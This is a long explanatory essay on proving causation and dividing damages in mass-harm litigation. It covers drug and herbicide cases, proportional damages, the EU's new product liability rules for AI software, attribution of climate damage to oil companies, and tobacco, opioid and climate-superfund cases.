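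Seven chemical companies settled veterans' claims over Agent Orange for $180 million in May 1984, just before trial. The judge, Jack Weinstein, thought the veterans' evidence of causation was weak, and a year later he dismissed the claims of those who had stayed out of the settlement. Under his plan for distributing the money, a veteran had to show exposure to Agent Orange and total disability, but not that the exposure had caused the disability. The families of veterans who had died could also claim. About 52,000 people were paid an average of $3,800.

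That payment was far too little for any veteran whom the herbicide had seriously injured, and more than the companies owed to any veteran it hadn't. Later reviews by the National Academies strengthened the veterans' case by finding sufficient evidence of a link between the herbicides and several cancers, including non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The government now pays disability benefits for these cancers without requiring individual veterans to prove the cause. A court that required conclusive studies in 1984 would have done so before scientists could complete them.

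With Bendectin, further research favored the company. Around 30 million pregnant women took the drug for morning sickness, and about 3% of all babies have a birth defect, so hundreds of thousands of these women would have had a child with one even if the drug was safe. Many parents sued. In the Texas case that established the doubling test, one of the parents' experts said her studies were consistent with a relative risk between 0.7 and 1.8, so the drug might have prevented some defects, caused some or had no effect. More than 30 studies found no good evidence that Bendectin caused birth defects.

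The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, won nearly all the cases but stopped making Bendectin in 1983, citing the cost of lawsuits and insurance. Birth defects didn't become less common afterwards, but hospital admissions for severe nausea in pregnancy doubled. Largely because of a danger that probably never existed, American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

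Drug companies argued for less liability by threatening to withdraw drugs. In 1988, California's highest court limited drug makers' liability in a case that arose from 69 DES lawsuits. A lawyer for one of the companies said that drug firms couldn't spread large damages over enough customers and could only "take that drug off the market", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Sharply Limits Liability of Drug Makers*. Bendectin shows that a drug can be withdrawn even when its maker keeps winning in court.

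### Damages in proportion to probability

Weinstein discussed proportional damages as another way to deal with uncertain causes when he approved the Agent Orange settlement. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers in a population from 1,000 to 1,100. The probability that it caused any one of them is about 9%, so under the usual rule nobody recovers damages, although its producers caused 100 cancers. Under proportional damages, each of the 1,100 patients would receive about 9% of their losses. The law professor David Rosenberg argued for this approach in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984).

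Proportional damages remove the sudden jump in liability at a doubling of risk. In the earlier example with an RR of 1.9, each of the 190 patients would receive about $474,000 instead of nothing. The company would pay $90 million, exactly the harm it caused, and would have the right incentive to make its product safer. An AI product with millions of users could do a lot of damage by slightly increasing a common harm, such as missed diagnoses, and the doubling test would let its developer ignore this. Developers may also be able to measure such an increase more easily than chemical companies can, because they can give randomly chosen users different versions of their software and compare the results.

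The drawback is that much of the money goes to the wrong people. Of the 190 patients, 100 receive $474,000 each for an illness the company didn't cause, and the 90 it injured receive less than half of what they lost. This is unacceptable to those who think compensation should correct a wrong between two particular parties, but it matters much less to those who mainly want to deter companies from causing harm, since the company pays the right total.

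Small errors in the science could also become very expensive. If courts had wrongly accepted that Bendectin had a relative risk of 1.1, Merrell Dow would have owed 9% of the damages for every birth defect among the children of women who took it. For perhaps 900,000 children with birth defects, and damages of $1 million each, its share would have been about $82 billion. The doubling test protects companies from this kind of mistake, because bias in a study can much more easily produce a false relative risk of 1.1 than a false one of 2. As a compromise, courts could award proportional damages only if several good studies agree and the increase in risk is larger than their likely errors.

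Some courts already award damages in proportion to the chance that the defendant caused the harm. If a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10%, many American courts will let the patient's family recover 30% of the damages. In 2006, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an award to the family of a smoker who had worked with asbestos and died of lung cancer. An expert had put the chance that asbestos was to blame at 55%, so the employer had to pay 55% of the damages. That same year, Britain's highest court divided damages among employers who had exposed workers to asbestos. Parliament quickly reversed this for mesothelioma, a signature disease of asbestos, so that a victim could recover full damages from any one of the employers.

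### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has chosen to make causation easier to prove rather than divide damages by probability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to write it into their own laws, and 11 of the 27 had started by December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker.

The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes its developer liable as a manufacturer. A developer may be liable for failing to supply a security update that its product needed. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone developed or supplied it as part of a business. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses.

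A claimant still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but the court will presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court will presume that it caused the harm if harm of that kind is typical of the defect. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

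A further presumption helps claimants who would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link because the case is technically or scientifically complex. They only have to show that the defect or link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology, and the link between a medicine and an illness as an example of a complex causal link. A patient whose cancer an AI system missed might therefore win without explaining how the model works.

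It is less clear how much the directive would help someone like a Vioxx patient. If a court found the drug defective, it might presume causation because heart attacks are typical of the defect. The company would reply that heart attacks are also common without the drug, and that its trial put the probability of causation at 48%. The directive doesn't specify whether this evidence would rebut the presumption, or whether 48% counts as "likely", so national courts will have to decide.

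European judges have accepted that a claimant may win without conclusive scientific evidence. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had not established a link, but the court ruled that a national court could rely on other evidence if it was serious, specific and consistent, such as the timing of the illness and the lack of any family history. This helps people injured by a product before scientists understand the harm, but it could also make a company pay for harm its product did not cause, which was the risk in the Bendectin litigation.

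The directive also changes the rules for victims who can't identify a manufacturer. They can sue the shop or distributor that supplied the product if it fails to name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month. People whose injuries are slow to appear will have up to 25 years after the product went on sale to sue, instead of 10. Many DES daughters would still have had difficulty, because few pharmacists could have said decades later whose pills they had sold. The directive doesn't provide for market-share liability.

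In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on negligence. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) sees both as responses to how hard it is for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence. Under the second proposal, a court could have presumed that a company's carelessness caused an AI system to produce a particular output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI system must therefore still rely mainly on national law and existing rules against discrimination. Even the withdrawn proposal would have required the applicant to prove that the system's output caused the loss, which is difficult if the system rejects only slightly more people from one group than it should.

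## Whether climate damage can be traced to one company

Carbon dioxide from every source mixes in the atmosphere, so a farmer whose crops fail in a heatwave can't tell whose oil was to blame, whereas a patient who took Vioxx knew which company had made it. Researchers therefore estimate how much warmer the world is because of one company's products, and then how much the extra warmth cost. This is a form of attribution, which means estimating how much of a change in climate or a loss is due to a given source of emissions.

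### Counting each company's emissions

In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, Heede (2013) calculated how much carbon 90 large producers of oil, gas, coal and cement had put on the market. He called them carbon majors. He started from production records, the earliest from 1854, and subtracted fuel that went into products such as plastics and asphalt. He multiplied the rest by its carbon content, then added emissions from the producers' own operations, such as leaking methane. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company that sold a billion barrels as fuel would be assigned about 400 million tonnes.

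Heede traced 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions from 1751 to 2010 to these 90 producers. His database, Carbon Majors, now covers 180 producers. State-owned companies account for 31% of all fossil carbon dioxide emitted so far and investor-owned companies for 24%, according to the Eco-Business article *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*. Even if courts made every investor-owned company pay its full share, about three-quarters of the damage would remain uncompensated.

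### Callahan and Mankin's estimate

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025), published in *Nature*, used this database to estimate how much income the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat linked to 111 companies. The estimate includes emissions from the fuel the companies sold as well as from producing it.

They first ran a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without one company's. The difference in temperature is that company's contribution. Chevron's products emitted 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon between 1920 and 2020, or about 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By 2020 the world had warmed by just over 1°C, and it would have been about 0.025°C cooler without Chevron's emissions.

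Next, they converted global warming into local heat, measured by the temperature of each region's five hottest days of the year. They used 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to find how much those days warm for each degree of global warming. If those days warm by 1.4°C per degree in some region, Chevron's 0.025°C of global warming becomes 0.035°C there.

The last step is to estimate the economic loss from the heat. *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, compared economic growth in hotter and cooler years within the same regions. In the tropics, growth fell by more than 1 percentage point for each extra degree on the hottest days. Regions with an average temperature below about 14°C lost little or gained. Growth usually recovered within two or three years, and the loss estimate accounts for that.

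Suppose a tropical region has a yearly income of $100 billion and loses 1 percentage point of growth per degree. An extra 0.035°C would cost it 0.035% of its income, or $35 million, in the first year. Callahan and Mankin added up such losses across the world's regions over 30 years. Their central estimate for Chevron was $1.98 trillion, with a 90% range from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. For all 111 companies, it was $28 trillion, with a range from $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

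The ranges come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times. Each run randomly combined one of 1,001 settings of the simple climate model, one of the 80 simulations of local heat, one of 1,000 versions of the link between heat and growth, and one of 250 estimates of regional incomes. Incomes are uncertain because many poor regions publish no figures, so the researchers inferred them partly from how brightly the regions shine at night. Most of the uncertainty in the results probably comes from the steps after the simple climate model, because that model's estimates of total warming mostly lie within about 17% of the average, whereas Chevron's range runs from 60% below the central estimate to 80% above it.

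Claimants usually sue over one event rather than 30 years of heat, so Callahan and Mankin also estimated Chevron's contribution to the losses from four heatwaves.

| Heatwave | Central estimate of loss | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.3 billion to $4.7 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3 billion | $0.05 billion to $7.1 billion |
| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | A gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion |
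| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4 billion to $61 billion |

A scientific journal might treat the Russian result as inconclusive because its range includes zero. But most of that range indicates a loss, and a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

The total also depends on when a court starts counting. A company responsible for 5% of the world's emissions since 1850 would account for $4.2 trillion of the heat losses. For the same 5% share, the figure is $3.3 trillion if the count starts in 1977, when Exxon's scientists made their first successful projection of warming, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of date to judges and juries, since it depends on when a company should have known better.

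### Disputes over the cost of heat

The most serious challenge to the last step comes from Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of attempts to blame disaster losses on climate change. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake* (2026), he reran the calculation with the original data and code and reported four errors. He thinks *Nature* should retract the original paper.

One problem is that the estimated losses change with the temperature scale. Pielke got $28 trillion in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in kelvins. The equation multiplies the temperature of the hottest days by the region's average temperature, so the result depends on where the scale's zero is. If these temperatures are 35°C and 25°C and both rise by 1°C, their product rises by 61, from 875 to 936. On the Kelvin scale, whose zero is 273 degrees lower, the same warming raises the product by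 607. Other terms in the 2022 equation cancel this difference, but according to Pielke, the 2025 calculation left some of them out. Correcting this alone cut the total by about 90%.

He also objects that Callahan and Mankin measured growth in US dollars, which makes a currency crash look like a fall in production. And when Honduras changed its source of regional data in 2001, output in 14 regions appeared to jump by 76% to 395% in a single year. Removing those 14 data points, out of more than 20,000, cut the total by a third. The fourth error, in matching heat to growth in later years, had made the losses look too small.

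With all four corrected, Pielke's totals run from a $5 trillion gain to a $2 trillion loss. Chevron accounts for about 7% of the published total, so its share would run from a gain of about $350 billion to a loss of about $140 billion. Both figures are far outside the published range of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion, which covers uncertainty about the numbers in the equation but not about whether it is the right equation. The objection about temperature scales is hard to answer, because the cost of a heatwave can't depend on whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Until Callahan and Mankin answer that objection, a court would have good reason not to rely on the published range.

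There is still good evidence that heat can reduce output, which is the question of general causation. *Climate shocks and the distribution of income and wealth* (2026), which covers 159 countries, found that each additional day above 30°C reduced a year's income growth by 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points, though the losses faded within two years. *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity* (Kerlin, 2026) reports another study's estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 cost $41 in lost work. At that rate, the 400 million tonnes from a billion barrels of oil would cost about $16 billion. These studies don't confirm any particular sum for Chevron.

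Some economists doubt that anyone can get such a sum from past data on whole economies. In a 2026 paper, Curtin and Burgess call the relationship between climate and growth "inscrutable" in such data, according to Pielke's AEI essay *The paper that breaks climate economics*. In December 2025, the German climate institute PIK announced that its researchers were retracting a different *Nature* study of climate and output because it needed such large corrections (PIK 2025). They said their revised results still supported its broad conclusions. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that such corrections show science working properly. That is a fair defence of the field, but a judge has to decide on the evidence available at trial.

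A local government might do better to base its claim on costs it can document, such as hospital care during a heatwave or a higher sea wall, than on national income. It would still need the earlier steps to show how much a company had added to the heat or the sea level.

### Users, rivals and benefits

Most of the emissions attributed to Chevron came from its customers. For large producers as a group, their own operations account for about an eighth of total emissions. If the same share applies to Chevron, holding it responsible only for its own operations would reduce the $1.98 trillion to about $250 billion.

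Oil companies argue that they shouldn't be responsible for emissions from fuel that a growing economy needs. Emmett Connaire, an analyst who works on the Carbon Majors database, rejects this argument and calls the largest producers some of the most obstructive opponents of climate policy (quoted in DeSmog's *Just 36 Companies Drove Half the World’s Climate-Altering Emissions in 2023*, 2025). Running the climate model can't settle this dispute. Leaving out the emissions of the world's airlines would give an equally valid result, because the damage from an airline's fuel depends on both the company that sold it and the airline that burned it.

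This could lead to double counting. If a court charged both an oil company and an airline for the full damage from the same tonne of jet fuel, the victim would be compensated twice for one loss. Heede avoids a similar problem among fuel companies by assigning oil only to the company that extracted it, and not also to the refinery or the filling station. But his accounts don't divide responsibility between producers and users, so a court would have to do that. Two towns can claim for the same tonne without double counting, because it adds to the heat in both.

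Another objection is that if Chevron had sold less oil, its rivals would have sold more. Callahan and Mankin hold everything else constant, including the rest of the oil trade. But a cut in supply raises the price, which leads other producers to pump more and customers to use less. If *s* measures how strongly rival producers respond to the price and *d* how strongly customers do, the share of the missing oil that nobody replaces is *d*/(*s* + *d*). When both respond equally, rivals replace half of it. Chevron's sales would then have added about half as much to warming, and the central estimate would fall to about $990 billion.

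Callahan and Mankin say their method does not depend on why the emissions disappear. Chevron might have sold the same oil and paid to capture or offset the carbon, in which case rivals would have had no missing supply to replace. This answers the objection only if a court thinks Chevron should have captured or offset the carbon. If Chevron's wrong was misleading the public, the relevant comparison is with a world in which it sold oil and told the truth, and nobody has modelled how much less oil people would then have burned.

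The objection also has a moral reply. A company that dumps poison in a river usually can't excuse itself by showing that a competitor would have dumped it instead. If every producer could use this defence, none would be responsible for the warming, even though their fuel together caused it. The objection is therefore strongest against a claim about how much difference one company made, and weak against a claim about the 111 companies as a group.

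Finally, the estimate leaves out the benefits of fossil fuels, which Callahan and Mankin acknowledge have been immense. They reply that customers already paid the companies for these benefits, and that a medicine's usefulness doesn't excuse its maker for failing to warn of side effects. They add that the worst losses fell on poor tropical countries, which benefited least. This reply is convincing when the person claiming damages is a farmer who has never owned a car, but less so when the claimant is a rich city that used oil for a century. The benefits still matter in deciding whether the world should have used less oil. The estimate also leaves out losses from floods, storms and rising seas, because it covers only extreme heat.

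### How much likelier an event became

In a simpler method, event attribution, researchers compare the probability of a particular flood or heatwave in today's climate, *p*₁, with its probability in a simulated climate without human emissions, *p*₀. The share of today's risk that is due to climate change is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. If RR is the risk ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, this share equals (RR − 1)/RR, which is also the formula for the probability that a drug caused a patient's illness.

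In 2003, the climate scientist Myles Allen proposed using this ratio in lawsuits. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, two-thirds of the risk is due to warming, and those who caused the warming would owe two-thirds of the damage. If warming has made the flood only 1.5 times as likely, the share is one-third, which would fail the doubling test that many courts apply to drugs. As with a heart attack, the ratio doesn't show whether this flood would have happened anyway.

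The formula is much harder to apply to one company. Suppose 1°C of warming has tripled the risk of a flood, and that each small increase in temperature multiplies the risk by the same factor. A company that contributed 0.025°C multiplied the risk by 3 to the power 0.025, or 1.028, so its share of the risk is only 2.7%. No single company would come close to doubling the risk.

Adding up such shares can also overcharge the companies. If 40 companies had each contributed 0.025°C, their shares would add up to 108% of the damage, although warming as a whole accounts for only 67%. This happens because the calculation removes one company's contribution at a time and leaves the other 39 in place. A court could correct for this by scaling the shares down to about 1.7% each. The problem hardly affects Callahan and Mankin's totals, because in their model losses rise almost in proportion to emissions.

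In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. They found that climate change had made the typical heatwave of the 2010s about 200 times more likely. Depending on the company, one producer's emissions were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the preindustrial climate. But today's climate also contains everyone else's emissions, so this finding does not prove that those heatwaves depended on any single company. If climate change had made a heatwave 200 times more likely, removing 0.025°C from 1°C of warming would reduce its likelihood by only about 12%, by the same calculation as for the flood.

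A change in an event's probability can also differ from the change in the damage it does. One study attributed the 2010 Russian heatwave mainly to natural variation, and another attributed it mainly to climate change. Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that both could be right, because most of the heat was natural but warming had made a heatwave that severe about three times as likely. Emitters would be liable for two-thirds of the damage under Allen's rule, but for much less under a rule based on the extra degrees of heat. Newman and Noy (2023), in *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, multiplied the losses from disasters by ratios like Allen's and attributed $143 billion a year to climate change. Callahan and Mankin think such ratios are often a poor measure of damage, because damage can depend on how intense an event was.

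For some disasters, researchers can directly estimate how much damage climate change added. Strauss and colleagues (2021) modelled Hurricane Sandy's flooding in and around New York with and without human-caused sea-level rise, and attributed about $8 billion of the roughly $60 billion in damage to that rise. Their method resembles what Lloyd and Shepherd call the storyline approach in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (2021), in which researchers take the storm as given and examine how climate change altered it. In a case against the US government, an opposing expert objected that a climate scientist using this approach had not connected it to the claimants' local circumstances. The Sandy study is less open to that objection because it modelled the flooding where it happened.

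The strength of the evidence depends on the type of weather. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) expresses most confidence in results for extreme heat, extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain, and least for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global climate models to simulate. It describes the attribution of losses, as opposed to weather, as an emerging field. Multnomah County in Oregon, which is suing oil companies over a 2021 heatwave, therefore has stronger scientific evidence than a town destroyed by a tornado would have. But the county may never present it, because the US Supreme Court is considering whether federal law preempts climate claims under state law, according to Claims Journal's *Climate Science Under Political Attack Reaches US Supreme Court* (2026).

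## Whether producers answer for what customers do with their products

A court could accept every step of the calculation for Chevron and still decide that Chevron owes nothing, because drivers, airlines and power companies burned the fuel. Tobacco and drug companies have similarly argued that smokers chose to smoke and that doctors chose to prescribe opioids. Those companies still agreed to pay American governments roughly $300 billion. No American court has yet ordered a fuel company to pay for climate damage.

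### Tobacco

From the 1950s to the early 1990s, smokers hardly ever won lawsuits against cigarette companies, usually because juries held the smokers responsible. The companies argued that everyone knew smoking was dangerous and that smokers had accepted the risk. In 1988, a New Jersey jury decided that Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, was 80% responsible for her own illness, and awarded nothing for it. The jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned that award and the family eventually dropped the case.

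In 1994, Mississippi sued tobacco companies for what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiff was the state, the companies couldn't argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. A state could also hope to prove its losses from statistics, without showing which patients cigarettes had made ill. For example, if a state insures 100,000 smokers at an average cost of $5,000 a year each, and similar non-smokers cost $4,000, smoking costs the state about $100 million a year. A Florida law of 1994 expressly allowed this kind of proof and let the state divide its costs among the companies by market share.

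The states also had evidence of deception. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Internal papers that reached the press soon afterwards showed that a senior lawyer at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, had called it addictive in 1963.

In November 1998, the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their advertising. The industry had already settled with the other four states for about $40 billion. Because the companies settled, the states never had to finish proving their case, which makes the deal a weak precedent for other industries. The deal also works much like a tax, since a company's yearly payment depends on how many cigarettes it sells. The two largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack within days, so smokers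 paid much of the cost.

### Opioids

Thousands of state, county, city and tribal governments sued the makers and sellers of opioid painkillers over the costs of addiction and overdoses. Many relied on the law of public nuisance, which forbids unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a clean river. A court can order whoever created a nuisance to pay for ending it, and the government that sues doesn't have to identify each person harmed.

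In 2019, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for a year of opioid addiction treatment and prevention. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed this in November 2021 by five votes to one. It held that nuisance law doesn't cover making and selling a lawful product, partly because a company can't control how people use its pills after selling them. Johnson & Johnson had also supplied only about 3% of the opioid painkillers prescribed to Oklahomans.

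The companies settled most of the other suits anyway. Three months after Johnson & Johnson won in Oklahoma, it and the three largest drug distributors completed a deal worth up to $26 billion. Later settlements with pharmacies and other manufacturers brought the total to more than $50 billion. A company with a good legal argument may still prefer to settle if it faces thousands of trials and could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in any of them.

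Climate claimants lack some of the evidence and legal grounds that these governments had. Mississippi was paying to treat its own residents for illnesses caused by smoking, and federal records showed how many opioid pills had gone to each county. Drug distributors also had a duty under federal law to report suspicious orders, so a county could point to a rule they had broken. A town in Colorado is harmed by emissions from fuel that people burned all over the world, nearly all of it legally.

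The fuel cases do have evidence of deception, including the projections by Exxon's scientists. That may matter because of how the US Supreme Court ruled on cigarette companies, which also argued that federal law protected them from state-law claims. In 1992, the Court held in Cipollone that a federal law on warning labels blocked many claims about inadequate warnings but left room for fraud claims.

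### Climate suits in American courts

More than two dozen claims against oil companies for misleading the public about climate change were pending in October 2026 (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). No American suit for climate damages had reached trial by then. Judges have mostly considered whether such suits are allowed.

| Suit | What the claimant wanted | Result | Main reason |
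|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power v. Connecticut (2011) | An order making five power companies cut their emissions | The claim under federal nuisance law failed | Congress had left the decision to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Kivalina v. ExxonMobil (2012) | The cost of moving an Alaskan village threatened by erosion | The claim failed | The appeals court gave the same reason; the trial judge had also found the link to the companies too weak |
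| City of New York v. Chevron (2021) | The cost of protecting the city from climate change | The claim failed | State law can't impose liability for worldwide emissions |
| Honolulu v. Sunoco (2023) | Damages for local harm from climate change | Hawaii's Supreme Court let the suit continue | Federal law didn't block claims under state law |

In the three defeats, the courts ruled mainly on which part of government may decide the issue. Causation was a factor only in the Kivalina case, and no appeals court ruled that a producer can never be held responsible for its customers' emissions.

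New York City and Honolulu got opposite rulings because the courts disagreed about whether judge-made federal law can still block state-law claims after Congress has replaced it. For about a century, federal judges had developed rules for pollution that crosses state lines. In 2011, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had replaced those rules for carbon dioxide from American power stations. The federal appeals court that covers New York reasoned that state law had never applied to such disputes, so it still doesn't unless the Act permits it. The courts in Hawaii, and later Colorado, reasoned that the judge-made rules no longer exist and so can't block state-law claims. In their view, a company has to show that the Act itself blocks the claim.

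### Boulder's suit

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018, seeking money towards the local costs of climate change. They claim that the companies are liable for nuisance and trespass because they knew fossil fuels would damage the climate, misled the public and kept selling the fuels. In 2021, a wildfire in the county destroyed about 1,000 buildings and became the costliest fire in the state's history.

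In 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court allowed Boulder's suit to continue. It held that judge-made federal law, once replaced by Congress, "plays no part" in deciding whether state law survives. The ruling settled only whether Boulder may sue. No court has yet decided whether the companies deceived anyone or caused any of the damage.

The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which agreed to consider whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from the effect of worldwide emissions on the climate. The Court also took up the question of whether it can hear the case yet, since it can generally review a state court's decision only when that decision is final.

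*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that ExxonMobil's lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, relied mainly on the Constitution at the argument on 5 October 2026. He said its structure prevents a state from regulating conduct in other states, or allowing lawsuits over it, even when that conduct does harm at home. The Trump administration supported the companies. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text supported such a rule. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that people can often sue in their own state over conduct elsewhere that injured them there.

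The justices seemed more receptive to the companies' argument from the Clean Air Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from outside their borders. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case was about deception rather than emissions. Kagan agreed that Boulder had made claims like those against tobacco and opioid companies, but suggested that its injuries seemed to depend on excessive emissions. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* likewise reports that the justices were reluctant to call such suits unconstitutional but doubted whether they could succeed.

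Russell's answer could save the suit but reduce what Boulder recovers, because the companies might then owe only for the extra fuel people burned as a result of the deception. Nobody has modelled that amount. Tobacco claimants faced a similar difficulty but never had to resolve it for a whole state, because the tobacco companies settled.

Several justices doubted that the Court should decide the case now. Shanmugam acknowledged that the companies' only harm so far was their legal bills, but said they face dozens of suits for billions of dollars and need to know whether those suits are allowed. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in another oil company, withdrew from the case, so the remaining eight justices could split evenly.

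The Court had not announced a decision by early December. If it dismisses the appeal or splits four to four, Boulder can continue its suit in Colorado, but judges in New York will still have to follow the 2021 ruling against New York City. An oil company could then owe damages for a heatwave in Boulder but not for a flood in Brooklyn. A ruling that the Clean Air Act blocks these claims would end most of the suits, though Congress could later amend the Act. If Boulder wins the appeal, it will still have to prove causation.

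### How Vermont and New York divide the cost

A cost-recovery law avoids some of these difficulties because legislators decide in advance who pays and on what basis. Karwacki and Mayland explain in *Superfund Climate Acts Under Threat* that the Vermont and New York acts follow the federal Superfund law of 1980, under which companies that owned a contaminated site or sent hazardous waste there must pay to clean it up. A judge can use companies' records to identify which of them used a particular dump, but the climate laws apply the same idea to the whole atmosphere.

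Vermont's Climate Superfund Act became law without the governor's signature on 30 May 2024, according to Sidley's *Vermont and New York Climate Acts are First in a Wave* (2024). Under the act, the state estimates what emissions from 1995 to 2024 have cost it, then bills large fossil-fuel producers for their shares. In *Legal Challenges to Vermont’s Climate Superfund Law*, Pillsbury expected the first bills by mid-2027.

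New York began by setting the total that companies must pay, at $75 billion. Its act covers companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024, counting the fossil fuel they extracted and the crude oil they refined anywhere in the world. These companies are strictly liable, so the state doesn't have to show that they deceived anyone. The act excludes companies that have too little connection with New York for its courts to have jurisdiction.

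Suppose the companies New York can bill account for 300 billion tons between them, and one of them for 15 billion. If they split the $75 billion in proportion, that company owes 5%, or $3.75 billion. That is 25 cents a ton, or about 10 cents for each barrel of oil. If every state charged as much per resident as New York, the companies would owe about 17 times as much in total, which is about $1.70 a barrel.

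New York's act counts both extraction and refining, so a barrel that one company pumps and another refines counts towards both companies' shares. This shifts part of the bill from companies that only extract oil or coal to those that refine, but the state can't collect twice because the total is fixed. The fixed total also means New York needs less attribution science than Vermont. A new estimate of the damage from heatwaves could change what a company owes Vermont, but not what it owes New York.

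### Why federal judges struck down New York's act

West Virginia, 21 other states, and coal, oil and business groups sued to block New York's law. On 31 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York ruled for them in *West Virginia v. James*. Chief Judge Brenda Sannes had to follow the 2021 decision against New York City, so the state's lawyers tried to show that their law was different.

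They argued first that legislators had passed the act, whereas the city had relied on law made by judges. Sannes did not think this mattered, since both are state law. She also quoted one of the act's sponsors, Senator Liz Krueger, who had said that courts kept telling climate claimants to go to the legislature, and that the legislature had now "accepted the invitation". Krueger meant this as a defence of the act, but Sannes used it as evidence that the act and the city's lawsuit had nearly the same goal.

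The state's better argument was that its law doesn't regulate emissions. A company's bill depends on what it produced up to 2024, so it would owe the same however much oil it pumped in 2027. Sannes replied that the Supreme Court has long treated compensation as "a potent method of governing conduct". She thought precedent settled the point, so she didn't require the challengers to prove that the law would affect emissions, and she set aside what economists on both sides had written about the question.

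Her answer is weak economically. The tobacco payments rise with every pack a company sells, which gives it a reason to raise prices, whereas New York's bill doesn't depend on future sales. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, nevertheless presented the ruling as protection from higher electricity and transport costs (West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Secures Major Legal Victory*). The fear of higher costs would be more reasonable if companies expected a similar bill for every future decade, because each barrel they sold now would add to what they owed later. Each of the fifty states could also choose a different rate.

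Once Sannes had decided that New York's act was like the city's lawsuit, the state could enforce it only if the Clean Air Act allowed it. The Clean Air Act lets a state control polluters within its own borders. For pollution from elsewhere, judges have read it to allow only claims under the law of the state where the pollution started. On this reading, New York can't use its own law to charge for oil that people burned in Texas. The Clean Air Act doesn't cover emissions abroad, but Sannes held that billing foreign producers would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

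New York also pointed out that in February 2026 the EPA had withdrawn its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and concluded that it had no authority to limit vehicles' emissions of them. The state thought the federal government was inconsistent in saying that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for state climate laws while denying that the Act allows such limits. Sannes answered that Congress had let the EPA choose whether and how to regulate, at least for power stations, and that disliking the EPA's choice doesn't entitle states to step in. Under her reasoning, the federal government can keep states from charging for emissions without limiting those emissions itself.

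Justin Mankin, one of the two researchers behind the estimate for Chevron, had given evidence for New York, and the challengers asked Sannes to exclude it. She never had to decide, because the act failed on the question of whether the state or the federal government has authority. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether scientists can trace the damage or whether producers should answer for what their customers do. Frazier had wanted to see how Vermont's law fared before anyone worked out the details of an AI version, but the New York ruling offers little guidance on how to divide the costs. It also relies on a long history of federal pollution law that wouldn't apply to an AI law.

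### Appeals, Vermont and Congress

On 23 September, a second federal judge, Kevin Castel, ruled against New York in a suit by the federal government and permanently barred the state from enforcing the act, according to Gravel2Gavel, a law firm's blog. New York has appealed both rulings (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026)). The appeals go to the court that rejected New York City's claim in 2021, so the state's best hope is that the Supreme Court, in deciding Boulder's case, rejects that court's reasoning.

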